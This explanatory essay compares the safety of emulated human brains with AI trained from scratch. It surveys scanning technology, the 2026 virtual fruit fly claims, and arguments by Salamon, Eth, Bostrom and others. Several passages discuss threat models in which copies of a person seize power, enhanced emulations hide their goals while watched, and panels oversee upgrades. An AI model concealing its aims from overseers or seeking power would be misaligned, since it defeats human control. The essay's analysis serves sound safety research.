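# Would emulated human minds be safer than artificial intelligence built from scratch?

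## What a brain emulation is and what it is being compared with

A whole brain emulation, or emulation for short, is a computer model of a particular person's brain that reproduces that person's thought and behaviour, including the capacity to learn. Nobody has built one. Popular writing often calls it mind uploading, and Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined it in technical terms in a 2008 roadmap. Neuroscientists hope to use emulations to learn how circuits of cells produce memory and decisions, and clinicians would like to test treatments on a model before trying them on a patient.

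Some writers on AI strategy argue that a brain emulation would be safer than an equally capable AI that engineers had designed or trained from scratch, because the emulation would start with human motives, behave in ways people already know, and not require anyone to write down human values. Others doubt that starting from a human mind adds much safety, or think that the answer depends on how and when emulations arrive.

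### Scan, model, run

Building an emulation would take three steps. The first is to scan the brain of the person to be copied, known as the template. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes how neuroscientists now scan the brains of small animals. They preserve the dead tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image every section with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of which neurons connect to which.

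The procedure destroys the brain, and the electron microscope images reveal little about the chemistry of the connections between neurons, such as which receptors are present. That chemistry helps determine how strongly one neuron affects another, so researchers also want recordings of the brain's activity made while it was alive.

In the second step, modellers turn the scan into equations. A common simple version, the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, adds up incoming signals, lets the total drain away over time, and fires when it crosses a threshold. More detailed versions track the channels through which charged particles enter and leave the cell. Every version has parameters, which are adjustable numbers such as the strength of a connection or the time a neuron needs to recover after firing. Modellers take some of these from the scan and tune the rest until the model's activity resembles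 the recordings. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that even a simple model neuron has between 100 and 10,000 parameters, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

The computer then runs the model, calculating each neuron's state from one moment to the next. The model needs a virtual or robotic body to provide sensory input and let its outputs have some effect. Its connections must also change with experience, or the emulated person could learn nothing after the scan.

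Zanichelli and colleagues follow Sandberg and Bostrom in separating emulation from simulation. A simulation matches what a system does, while an emulation does so by reproducing the system's internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may copy the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

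A model can qualify as an emulation and still be inaccurate. Zanichelli and colleagues list the minimum features a model needs to count as an emulation, including a verified wiring diagram, connections that grow and disappear, and interacting chemical signals. They treat accuracy as a separate measurement. Fidelity is this report's term for that accuracy, meaning how closely an emulation matches its template in motives and learning as well as in skill. An emulation could match in some of these respects but not others. For example, a copy of a chemist might keep her knowledge of chemistry but lose her patience or her scruples.

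### AI from scratch, and AI that borrows from the brain

The other side of the comparison is de novo AI, which engineers design or train from scratch without copying a brain. Today this means machine learning systems, above all large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* explains how developers train them. The model starts with random parameters and predicts the next word of a text. A learning procedure compares the prediction with the real text, adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, and repeats this across an enormous amount of text. Later rounds of training often score whole answers instead of single-word predictions.

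The training objective is the score that such a procedure adjusts a system to raise. An emulation has no objective of this sort. Modellers do tune some of its parameters, but they do so to match the activity of the original brain closely, not to make the model better at a task.

Someone has to choose a machine's objectives, and it is difficult to state what people value precisely enough for a machine to pursue it without disastrous gaps. This is called the value specification problem. Suppose a hospital puts a machine in charge of its wards and scores it on how few patients die there. The machine can improve its score by sending dying patients home. If the hospital amends the rule to count deaths within thirty days of discharge, the machine can improve its score by turning away the sickest patients. A conscientious nurse needs neither rule, because she knows what the hospital is for. *NeuroAI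 for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) sums up the aim as getting AI systems to "do what we mean, not what we say".

An accurate emulation of the nurse would also know what the hospital is for, and much of the case for emulations depends on this. It is less clear how badly the problem affects current language models, which learn a great deal about human values from text. Even with a perfect objective, a trained system can end up pursuing a goal that its trainers did not intend, a failure known as goal misgeneralization.

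Neuromorphic AI lies between the two. It borrows some of the brain's organisation without copying any person's mind. (Engineers also use "neuromorphic" for a type of computer chip.) Mineault and colleagues survey several ways to build it. Researchers could train a vision system to represent images as the brain does, fine-tune an existing AI on brain recordings, or try to work out what the brain's own learning processes reward and build that into a machine. They favour selective copying, in which engineers reproduce useful properties such as robust perception and the capacity for cooperation and leave out known human failings. Because the resulting system would not be a copy of a particular person, there would be no original whose character people could look up, and the argument from familiar human motives does not apply to it without further evidence.

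### Where the technologies stand in late 2026

Machine learning systems already do much skilled work. Schons wrote in October 2025 that language models surpassed humans in many cognitive tasks, and the systems of late 2026 are stronger. They also do some of the work in emulation research. Better microscopes and AI that traces neurons helped cut the cost of reconstructing one neuron from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

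Emulation is at a much earlier stage. The table draws on Zanichelli and colleagues and on Schons's guide and essay.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Share of neurons recorded at once | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete, from about ten individuals | About 50% | Whole nervous system in a virtual body, with a few behaviours |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80% | Mostly single circuits |
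| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | About 1% | Whole brain, with simplified neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | About 2% | Parts of the brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | Close to 0% | Full number of neurons, with guessed wiring |

The complete map with the most neurons covers a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. Researchers at Google and the Janelia Research Campus published it on 3 September 2026. It contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections (Gil, 2026, *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain*).

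The human entry in the last column of the table is less impressive than it sounds. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. According to Schons's essay, the model ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so five minutes of brain time took about ten hours. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of a researcher's own brain, at a resolution far too coarse to make out a single cell, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth as many connections as a real one. The model was loosely based on one man's brain, but it could not have preserved anything about him as a person.

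Money and computing power are only part of the difficulty. Neuroscientists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 and still cannot reproduce its brain activity in a computer. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT who works on digital brains, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information. That seems right, though sceptics sometimes draw a stronger conclusion from the worm. As Schons points out, the best recordings cover about half of a worm's neurons when it is held still and under a third when it moves, so nobody has yet tried to reproduce its brain activity using complete wiring and activity data. Paired wiring and activity data from the same individual are exceptionally rare in any species, and a copy of a particular person would seem to need them.

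Forecasts differ widely even for the next step, mapping a whole mouse brain. Schons thinks researchers could do it in about five years for $100 million, while the McGovern Institute cites an estimate of 10 to 15 years. If researchers produce that map, they will still have to work out how to turn the wiring into behaviour. Schons expects the first human brain to run on a computer within the next few decades.

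### The fruit fly of March 2026

The best-known claim of success came from Eon Systems, a San Francisco company. In March 2026 it released a video in which a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. Michael Andregg, the chief executive, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

The company explained the system a few days later in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The system combines a published model of the fly's brain, with about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and a published model of its body. When the body touches virtual sugar or dust, the software activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The software then reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body (a real fly has more than 1,000) and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or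 "groom". Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle starts again.

So the brain model chooses among behaviours that the body model can already perform. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a detailed critique from the same month, shows how little the video can prove. If a three-line script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise, walk forward) replaced the connectome, viewers would see much the same thing.

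Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a related point by experiment. Her team connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to link the worm's motor neurons to the fly's leg muscles, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia, who took no part in either project, thought that any random network might produce a walking fly if connected to the body in this way, as The Transmitter reported in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. The Transmitter says Eon joined its parts by reinforcement learning, whereas Eon describes imitation-trained controllers and connections that its staff chose by hand. On either account, the walking comes from training outside the connectome.

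Eon has conceded much of this. Philip Shiu, its head of engineering and a co-author of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, told The Transmitter that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. People who want emulation to succeed were at least as critical as the outside scientists. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation proposed testing whether the model's internal activity matches a real fly's and whether it carries the memories of an individual. The foundation considers a model that fails those tests generic. In September, the male fly's connectome prompted new demonstrations, with flies apparently playing video games. Mineault (2026) examined the ones whose code he could find and repeated in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies".

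The underlying brain model is a real achievement because it uses little more than the wiring to predict which neurons respond to sugar or to a touch on the antennae. But its omissions matter more for safety. Eon acknowledges that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. These are the parts of a brain closest to motive, and without them there would be no reason to expect an emulation to have the character of the original.

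### A conditional claim

On this evidence, human-level AI built from scratch looks much more likely to arrive before an emulated human. That affects how much anyone should invest in emulation, but it does not show that emulations would be dangerous. The safety claim is that if emulations existed, they would be safer than the AI that would otherwise exist. People can accept or reject this claim whether or not they expect emulations to be built soon.

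The two questions are easy to confuse. Schons writes that he took up brain emulation mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI, hoping that systems which drew on human brains would share human values, and that he is now less certain, "given the velocity of AI development". That speed is a good reason to doubt that emulation will be ready in time, but it is irrelevant to how an emulation would behave once someone switched it on.

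The condition "if emulations existed" is ambiguous. It might mean accurate copies, or whatever a company in a hurry would build, and the fruit fly episode suggests that a rough copy could be described as an accurate one. An argument that holds for accurate copies may fail for rough ones.

Researchers at the McGovern Institute disagree among themselves about whether an emulation would be conscious. The answer matters a great deal for how people should treat emulations. The safety comparison is about what emulations would do, so it doesn't require deciding whether they would be conscious.

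## The case that emulations would be safer

Since about 2010, philosophers and AI strategists have argued in talks, papers and online discussions that emulations would be safer than AI built from scratch. They stress different points, but their reasons fit together into one argument:

1. An accurate emulation would have its template's motives, including the template's concern for other people.
2. Nobody would therefore have to state human values precisely enough for a machine to follow them.
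3. People already know a great deal about how humans behave, so they could choose templates carefully, recognise signs of trouble and prepare safeguards.
4. The first emulation would be about as capable as its template.
5. If an early emulation turned out badly, people could therefore survive the mistake and correct it.
6. AI built from scratch might have almost any motives, would behave in unfamiliar ways, and might already be far more capable than people when its faults came to light.
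7. Emulations would therefore be safer than the AI that would otherwise exist.

The argument needs the statement about AI built from scratch because even a proof that emulations were fairly safe would not show that they were safer than the alternative.

### Human motives

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon starts from the danger of powerful AI in general. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.) An intelligent system with goals looks for ways to rearrange the world to suit them. A more intelligent system can rearrange more of it, and most very large changes would kill people. Values differ sharply even between animal species, and Salamon thinks machines could have a much wider range of values. She compares designing a powerful AI that would leave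 human life intact to threading a needle. An emulation would start with human values, which occupy a small part of that range.

A machine could be dangerous without being hostile. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) imagines a very powerful system that values scientific progress and is neutral about whether humans exist. He thinks we could not expect humans to survive alongside it in the long run.

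This reasoning assumes that intelligence does not bring good values. Chalmers links the assumption to David Hume's view that a perfectly rational being could want anything. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right, and if greater intelligence brings greater rationality, a sufficiently intelligent machine might become benign whatever its origins, and emulations would lose much of their advantage. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain.

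Chalmers divides advanced AI into human-based systems, meaning emulated or enhanced humans, and everything else. Human-based systems would probably keep the basic values of their human sources, though their other values might change with their circumstances. For example, emulations might share biological people's basic wish to survive, which could lead them to value emulations more highly than biological people do. Emulations would also inherit human failings, but he thinks it counts in their favour that these are "imperfections that we understand well". He concludes only that the risks "may be correspondingly smaller". Still, the first of his maxims for handling the arrival of machines more intelligent than people is that human-based AI should come first, if possible.

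Some later advocates call emulations "digital people" and claim that they would deserve about as much trust as anyone else. This is a modest standard, since people don't fully trust every stranger, but they have a lot of practice judging how far to trust one another.

Proponents have some reason from neuroscience to expect an emulation to have human motives as well as knowledge and skill. According to Mineault and colleagues, evolution shaped the human brain to place strong constraints on behaviour, which allow people to learn from a society and take part in it. If those constraints are part of the brain's structure, an accurate emulation would have them too. Mineault and colleagues themselves, however, prefer selective copying.

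If an emulation does keep the motives of the person it copies, nobody has to solve the value specification problem for it. The nurse in the earlier hospital example could not write down everything she values about patient care, but she would not have to, because her emulation would already value the same things.

### A relatively known quantity

Salamon calls emulations "a relatively known quantity" compared with other AI. Her claim is about uncertainty as well as average behavior. An engineer might prefer a familiar steel with known weaknesses to a new alloy that could turn out stronger or shatter in the cold. Similarly, a planner who worries most about irreversible disasters might prefer emulations even if the unfamiliar AI would, on average, behave equally well.

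Because emulations would be more or less like humans, Salamon argues, people could also build more of the safety infrastructure before the technology arrived. A hospital that expected to employ an emulated doctor could already write rules on conflicts of interest and second signatures for dangerous drugs, because it knows how human doctors go wrong. Writing rules would be harder for an AI whose design nobody had settled on yet.

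Testing could then go further than it can with biological people. Someone could save an emulation, put it in a difficult situation, observe its response, and restart it from the saved state with one detail changed. An employer could offer the same emulated accountant a bribe in a hundred different ways without her remembering the earlier offers. Salamon suggests that repeated testing, combined with carefully limited roles, could make a system of emulations more predictable than any individual in it. She compares this to the Panopticon, the prison design that lets guards watch every inmate, and acknowledges that moral objections might rule it out.

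Engineers can restart both emulations and language models from a saved state, so repeatable tests favour emulations only if testers can interpret an emulation's behaviour better than a language model's. That seems plausible for an accurate copy of a human mind, since a tester who saw an emulated accountant hesitate over a bribe would have some idea why.

Salamon heavily qualifies all this. She illustrated the downside of human values with a picture of marching soldiers. She warns that emulations could lose their values through competition, that people who edited emulated brains could quickly make them inhuman, and that a group of copies of one person might seize power. She expects a world with emulations to give way eventually to something more lasting, such as totalitarianism, human extinction, or a controlled or uncontrolled intelligence explosion (a process in which machines repeatedly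 design more intelligent machines). Still, she thinks that passing through a period with emulations would probably improve the odds of a good outcome, partly because fast emulations could work on AI safety during that time.

### Mistakes that people could survive

Daniel Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, puts more weight on what would happen if something went wrong. He argues that anyone who builds AI from scratch must find a way to give a machine any chosen set of values and must also solve the value specification problem. He asks how anyone would explicitly specify fairness or happiness. In his view, an emulation would avoid both tasks if its makers built it correctly, and would be "generally safe" even without much research on AI safety.

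Eth argues that small errors in building an emulation would be tolerable, because brains are resilient to small disturbances. He sees no reason to expect the same of AI built from scratch. People keep functioning after a bad night's sleep or a mild concussion. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical memo from 2026, provides stronger evidence that brains are resilient, which is that patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak. But it also reports that drugs and minor genetic differences can noticeably change personality. Resilience is therefore better evidence that a flawed emulation would work than that it would keep the character of the person it was copied from.

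The other half of Eth's comparison is weaker now, because trained language models also tolerate small errors. Engineers routinely round off the models' parameters to save memory, and the models usually keep most of their skill.

Eth's next safeguard is to screen emulations for antisocial tendencies, using methods that psychologists and psychiatrists already have. They could also examine the template before the scan and talk to people who had known her for decades. No comparable methods existed for AI built from scratch. But psychologists developed their methods on biological people, so the results of testing an emulation would be informative only to the extent that the emulation was accurate.

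Screening would sometimes fail, so some proponents would begin with a large and varied group, perhaps a thousand people, in which the decent majority could restrain anyone dangerous who got through. They add that the public could follow the debate, because most people can understand the danger of giving power to a copy of a cruel man, while few can judge whether an unfamiliar piece of software is safe.

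Eth also expects the choice of whom to upload to favour good character, since uploading someone much more ethical than oneself would appeal to more people than uploading someone much less ethical. He admits that unscrupulous people might pay for their own uploading, and that in the economy Robin Hanson describes in *The Age of Em*, market forces favouring the most profitable workers could overwhelm any preference for ethical ones.

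Finally, Eth argues that a single emulation, even a malicious one, would be unlikely to take over the world. When he wrote, there were about seven billion beings with human-level intelligence, and none had managed to do so. By contrast, AI built from scratch might be vastly more capable than the smartest humans when it first arrived.

This difference comes from how people would make the two systems. An emulation's makers would aim to reproduce a particular person, so success would give them a system with roughly that person's abilities. A training objective sets no such limit, because a procedure that raises a system's score need not stop when the system reaches human level. Eth adds that a brain's tangled structure would make an emulation harder to improve quickly, which would give people more time to stop it.

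The comparison with seven billion people works best for a single emulation at ordinary speed. Software is easy to copy, and Salamon lists copying and faster hardware among the main reasons to expect digital minds to change the world quickly. The first emulations might not have those advantages on a large scale. By the memo's estimates, each would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips and could run at no more than about five times human speed. These estimates lend some support to the idea that the first emulations would be manageable, although the memo rejects most of the case for emulations.

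### Eth's J-curve

Eth summarises his comparison in a graph that plots how safe he expects an AI to be against how closely it resembles a human brain.

De novo AI is at the left, with little resemblance to a brain. Its makers must give it values, but Eth assumes that its design is relatively clean, which should make this easier. Further right, engineers borrow more of the brain's organisation, which makes the design messier and the system harder to align with any particular values. The system still has no human values of its own, so expected safety falls. Neuromorphic AI is near the bottom of the dip. Eth takes this part of the reasoning from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which ranks neuromorphic AI as the most dangerous of the three kinds.

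Near the right-hand side, the system resembles a brain so closely that it also has compassion and other human values. Messiness matters less there because nobody has to install those values. Expected safety rises again and ends higher than it started, so the curve is shaped like a J instead of a U.

Eth draws the graph without an equation or data, but its logic is easy to write down. If *x* is similarity to the brain, expected safety is

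S(x) = S(0) − m(x) + v(x),

where m(x) is the safety lost through messiness and v(x) is the safety gained from human values. Both are zero when x is zero. The curve dips if m grows first, and emulations come out safer than de novo AI only if v is larger than m at full similarity. The graph assumes this and does not prove it.

Much depends on where v starts to rise. If human values appear only in a very accurate copy, a rough emulation would be in the dip with neuromorphic AI, and a company could build something quite like a person that was less safe than either extreme. Eth places a simulation of a generic human brain somewhere between neuromorphic AI and an emulation. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* proposes a system of roughly this sort, which would need no scan because it would simulate a nervous system's development from the beginning. The paper argues that superintelligence that started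 from simulated humans "should be safer". On Eth's graph, whether it was safer would depend on how much of ordinary human motivation the simulated development produced.

The left-hand side of Eth's graph also looks different in 2026. Eth defined de novo AI as the product of algorithms that programmers conceive, and he treated it as the tidy option. Today's leading systems are trained and are messy too, which lowers the starting point of the curve and makes the case for emulations look better. But these systems also learn from human writing, and if they acquire human values from it, the starting point rises. Eth's two considerations are still useful, but resemblance to a brain is no longer a very good guide to either of them.

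### Why developers would gain little by cutting corners

Proponents also argue that emulation is close to all-or-nothing. Developers of AI built from scratch can choose among many designs that work, some much safer than others. A company in a race may pick the design it can finish first and leave safety research for later, and it will still have a capable product.

An emulation's skills and motives would come from the same copied brain. A company that hurried the scan or guessed at the brain's chemistry would probably get a model that could not reason properly, so it would have to fix the errors before it could sell anything. Proponents argue that by the time an emulation of a chemist could do the chemist's job, it would also have something close to the chemist's conscience. On this view, most of the remaining safety work would be preparing laws and institutions.

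This argument is attractive because it does not rely on developers being careful, but it assumes that skills and motives would fail together. Its proponents accept that a damaged emulation might be usable, though they expect the trade-off between speed and safety to be milder than with other AI. A copied chemist who kept her knowledge but lost her scruples, as in the earlier example, would defeat the argument. Eon's fruit fly gives a small reason for concern, since its brain model can trigger feeding and grooming without most of the parts of a brain closest to motive. However, a fly's feeding response is much simpler than a chemist's job, and a human emulation that could not learn would be of little use to an employer.

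### Which premises carry the conclusion

The case that emulations would be safer rests mainly on their inheriting human motives. If an emulation and an AI built from scratch were equally capable, but the emulation had ordinary human motives and the AI's motives might be almost anything, the emulation would be safer, even if nobody could predict either one in detail. Nobody would have to specify the emulation's values, but only because it inherits them, so this is not a separate argument for its safety. If the copy failed to preserve the original person's motives, its makers would have to specify values after all, in a system they had not designed to be adjustable.

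Another reason to expect emulations to be safer is that human-level ability would limit the damage they could do, even if their motives were bad. This limit would hold only while emulations remained few, slow and unenhanced. An AI built from scratch that could do no more than a person would be limited in the same way, so the argument favors emulations only if the AI that would otherwise exist is likely to pass human level before people can correct it.

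Familiarity with human minds would not be enough to make emulations safer. They would also need good motives or limited power. Historians understand many tyrants quite well, but those tyrants were still dangerous to live under. Knowledge of human behaviour helps people choose better templates and notice problems sooner. The all-or-nothing claim also supports the case, because it gives a reason to think that the emulations companies built would be accurate enough for the argument about motives to apply.

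Some opponents of emulation research accept much of this. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that a true human emulation "would be very helpful to humanity" but objects that partial progress would speed up other AI. The 2026 memo goes further and calls the safety case itself weak. It considers copying trusted people, enhancing an emulation into a safe superintelligence, and using one as a reference for human values, and finds none of these convincing. It also questions the premise about AI built from scratch, on the grounds that language models already contain a rich model of human values and researchers can see more of what happens inside them than inside a person. When Salamon, Chalmers and Eth made their arguments, the AI they were comparing emulations with was still largely hypothetical.

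## The case that a human template buys little safety

The sceptics were also comparing emulations with AI that did not yet exist. Salamon worried about software that might have almost any motives, but many of the sceptics pictured software that careful engineers had designed to be understood. A copied human brain looks much less attractive compared with that.

Nick Bostrom gives the best-known version of this case in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He considers three possible advantages of emulations over AI built from scratch: people might understand their performance better, emulations might inherit human motives, and they might bring a slower takeoff, meaning a slower rise from human-level machine intelligence to something far beyond it. He doubts all three, but he does not claim that emulations would be more dangerous than other AI.

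### Enhancing a mind that nobody designed

Bostrom accepts that an emulation's abilities would probably be easier to understand than an AI's. People have long experience of what human intelligence does well and badly, and when he wrote they had no experience of human-level AI. But that experience applies to the mind as it was scanned, and is little help in predicting how the mind would respond to changes meant to make it more capable. A hospital might know how good an emulated surgeon was when it switched her on, but not how doubling her working memory would affect her judgement.

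Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, had already considered such upgrades in his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In a passage that a blog reprinted as *AI versus human intelligence enhancement* (2009), he imagines someone nervous about AI who would rather augment humans first. He thinks the brain is badly suited to augmentation. Its parts evolved to work with one another as they are, so an apparently sensible change, such as enlarging the frontal cortex, puts the rest of the brain in conditions it never evolved to handle. An emulation that tried to enhance itself might go mad before it became much smarter.

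Other sceptics added that an upgrade could leave an emulation sane but change what she cared about. To prevent that, engineers would need a way to tell whether her values had changed, which seems to require an account of what her values were. The first upgrade would then bring back the value specification problem, which copying a brain was supposed to avoid.

That conclusion is a little too strong. People can often tell that a friend has changed without being able to define her character, and Bostrom proposes a procedure that relies on such judgement. Engineers would try each enhancement on a small group of emulations, and a panel of unenhanced emulations would study the results. The other emulations would receive the enhancement only if the panel was satisfied. If the enhancement had corrupted the first group, that group would get no more upgrades and lose its say in important decisions.

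As Bostrom himself points out, the panel could check its tests only on minds within the existing range of ability, but would then have to use them on minds outside it. Enhanced emulations might also hide their goals while they knew others were watching. Small steps and long trials would help, although a developer racing against competitors might not have time for them.

This objection concerns modified emulations. It is much weaker against an emulation that people run unmodified, so its importance depends on whether people would be content to leave emulations as they are.

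### What a faithful copy would inherit

Bostrom's first doubt about motives is that capturing what a person cares about might require a very accurate emulation. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, adds that it might take more accuracy than an emulation would need to do useful work. If so, the claim that emulation is all-or-nothing would fail. Around the time of the book, Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that an imperfect technique would probably come first and produce a "distorted human-ish mind".

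Even a perfect copy of a human mind might not be very safe, in his view, because humans can be "untrustworthy, selfish, and cruel". Developers would presumably choose exceptionally virtuous people as templates, but they would have seen that virtue only in an ordinary human life, whereas the emulation might be in strange surroundings, far more intelligent than before, and have a chance to take over the world.

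Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, illustrate the sceptics' position with the example that an emulation might behave less morally than its template because its environment and abilities would be so different. This could happen even if the scan were accurate. An accurate emulation of an honest judge would do whatever the judge would have done with unlimited power, and nobody has ever seen how she would use it. How worrying this is depends on how people who were honest without power behave once they have it.

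In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky observes that the United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war for decades, but with close calls such as the Cuban Missile Crisis. A species that wants to last a million years must bring its yearly risk of destruction close to zero. He thinks that if future minds have the same mixture of heroism and selfishness as the minds in history books, humanity might survive another decade or century, but not a million years.

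An emulation as trustworthy as a decent person would fail this test, but every human government would too, and Salamon did not expect a world run by emulations to be permanent. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason not to rely on unimproved human nature forever, but it doesn't establish whether emulations or some other AI would be more dangerous during the first few decades.

Bostrom grants that emulations would be more likely to have human-like motives than an AI that might care only about paperclips or the digits of pi. He says that whether this is reassuring depends on one's view of human nature. The concession still matters, because the case for emulations requires only that they be safer than AI built from scratch.

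His preferred route to superintelligence also relies on human beings. In The Conversation, he suggests first improving people's biological intelligence, perhaps through genetic engineering, along with their institutions, so that a more competent humanity could oversee the arrival of advanced machines. He evidently would trust enhanced humans with a great deal, perhaps because, unlike emulations, they would still be biological people living among others like them and couldn't make a thousand copies of themselves overnight. If so, he is worried less about human nature than about the position an emulation would be in.

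### Doubts about a slower takeoff

Bostrom gives two reasons why emulations might slow the takeoff. First, emulating a brain uses computing power less efficiently than AI could, so there would probably be less hardware overhang, which is computing power already in place when a new kind of mind first works. Second, an AI might combine all the available computers into one enormous intellect, whereas emulations might surpass biological people only in speed and numbers.

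Bostrom finds these reasons inconclusive, and *Superintelligence 27* adds that there are unusual grounds for expecting abrupt progress in emulation, which would make the takeoff faster. A slow takeoff would give people more time to keep machines under control, but it would also make it more likely that many competing powers shared the world afterwards, and Bostrom is very doubtful that this would be desirable. Even if emulation started safely, the transition to superintelligent AI would still be to come.

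### The appeal of a mind that someone designed

Much of Bostrom's scepticism comes from a general view that machines are safer when their builders understand them. In The Conversation, he favours a mathematical approach to AI in which developers work from first principles. He says a student who works out the answers in an exam probably understands more than one who copies them from a classmate. He would like developers to be able to prove theorems about how a system will behave as its intelligence grows.

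To copy a brain, the makers of an emulation would need good models of neurons, but they would not need to know how neurons produce a thought or a promise. Yudkowsky wanted the makers of AI to understand how it works. He hoped they would build it as "the exact application of an exact art", with a goal that stayed precisely the same while the machine repeatedly improved itself. A human brain, and therefore an emulation of one, has no clearly stated goal to preserve.

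A designed mind might also be easier to control. Bostrom notes that social scientists cannot reliably predict revolutions, despite having a huge amount of data about human beings, while artificial agents could have fairly simple designs and explicitly stated motives. Some sceptics in online discussions argued more bluntly that emulation would put agents in charge whose brains nobody understood, whereas engineers could configure a machine they had built themselves. They added that engineers seldom make things by copying nature in detail.

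Bostrom is more cautious, concluding that it is unclear whether emulations or artificial agents would be easier to govern. Artificial agents might lack traits that help keep human institutions stable, such as fear, pride, remorse, attachment to friends and family, and the unconscious body language that makes it hard for people to conceal their intentions. Small changes to an artificial agent's algorithms might also cause large jumps in its ability.

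### How AI came to be built

Bostrom questioned whether an emulation would respond to enhancement more predictably than an AI "engineered by competent safety-conscious programmers". The leading AI systems of 2026 don't fit that description well, even where their programmers are competent and care about safety, because a language model's skills and tendencies depend on parameters set by training rather than chosen by engineers.

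Bostrom objected to brute-force methods, which use massive computing power in place of insight, because they could succeed even if developers only partly understood what they were building. The same objection applies to training a language model.

In his 2008 chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky was already complaining that neural networks were opaque and that their users had no idea how they reached decisions. His "nightmare scenario" was a world with mature, powerful and publicly available AI techniques that could not produce safe AI unless researchers redid three decades of work. The industry went on to build its most capable systems out of neural networks. By his 2008 standards, both current AI and emulations would be unsuitable, so citing his case for designed minds as a reason to prefer current AI misreads it.

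Mathematical proof looks no closer for trained systems. According to a review by Everitt and colleagues, Jilk and co-authors replied to the sceptics in 2017 that it would probably be hard to prove anything about any kind of human-level AI. One method, which Everitt and colleagues call a breakthrough, could verify the behaviour of networks with 300 artificial neurons in eight layers. Methods have had years to improve since, but a large language model has billions of parameters, and it is hard even to say what a proof of its good conduct should state. Everitt and colleagues left open whether technical research would ever produce guarantees stronger than the trust people could place in an emulation.

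Emulations are no safer now that AI is built by training. Engineers would still be unable to predict what an upgrade would do to an emulation, an inaccurate copy might still lack the original person's scruples, and power might still corrupt an accurate copy. But these doubts are now weaker reasons to prefer AI built from scratch, because its builders do not fully understand it either.

AI built from scratch may keep an advantage over emulations in how predictably it can be enhanced, but the advantage comes from practice rather than design. Developers who retrain or enlarge a language model cannot say in advance exactly how its behaviour will change, so they lack the predictability that Bostrom hoped design would bring. But they have done it many times and seen the results, whereas nobody has ever enhanced an emulation. Practice has also reduced the advantage emulations had from being more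 familiar to us. When Bostrom granted them that advantage, nobody had used an AI with anything like human abilities, but millions of people now use language models at work.

The doubt about power has lost more of its force. An honest person's emulation with power over the whole world would be in a situation where nobody had tested her, but so would a trained system with the same power. The doubt is a reason to prefer the trained system only if that system's motives would be more stable under temptation, and training alone is no evidence that they would be.

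The change could help either side of the argument about motives in general, for the same reasons that the left-hand end of Eth's curve was uncertain. If language models have acquired something like human motives from text, Bostrom conceded too much when he compared emulations with a paperclip machine. His doubts about takeoff are mostly unaffected, because they concern how efficient brains and computers are more than whether anyone understands the software.

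The claim that engineers could control a machine more easily than a copied person also partly holds, mainly for moral reasons. Bostrom mentions that AI might involve fewer moral complications than human uploads. He describes a hierarchy of digital minds in which supervisors could pause, delete or punish their subordinates, and compares it to a North Korean labour camp. He suggests that if the subordinates were emulations, they should at least be volunteers who could withdraw at any time. Most developers would not think of offering a language model that choice. An employer who offered it to an emulation would have to accept that she might quit partway through the work, perhaps because she disliked being watched.

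## The case that the answer depends on how and when emulations arrive

Salamon and Eth thought emulations would probably make the future safer, and Bostrom doubted it. Other strategists give no general verdict. They think the technology could be fairly safe or very dangerous, depending on the computers available when it arrives, how researchers developed it, and whether other AI arrived first.

### Fast computers, early scans and stolen machines

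In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Eckersley and Sandberg asked whether emulation had predictable features that could make it catastrophic, and whether policy could make it safer. They concluded that the risk probably depends on the order in which the research leading up to emulation happens.

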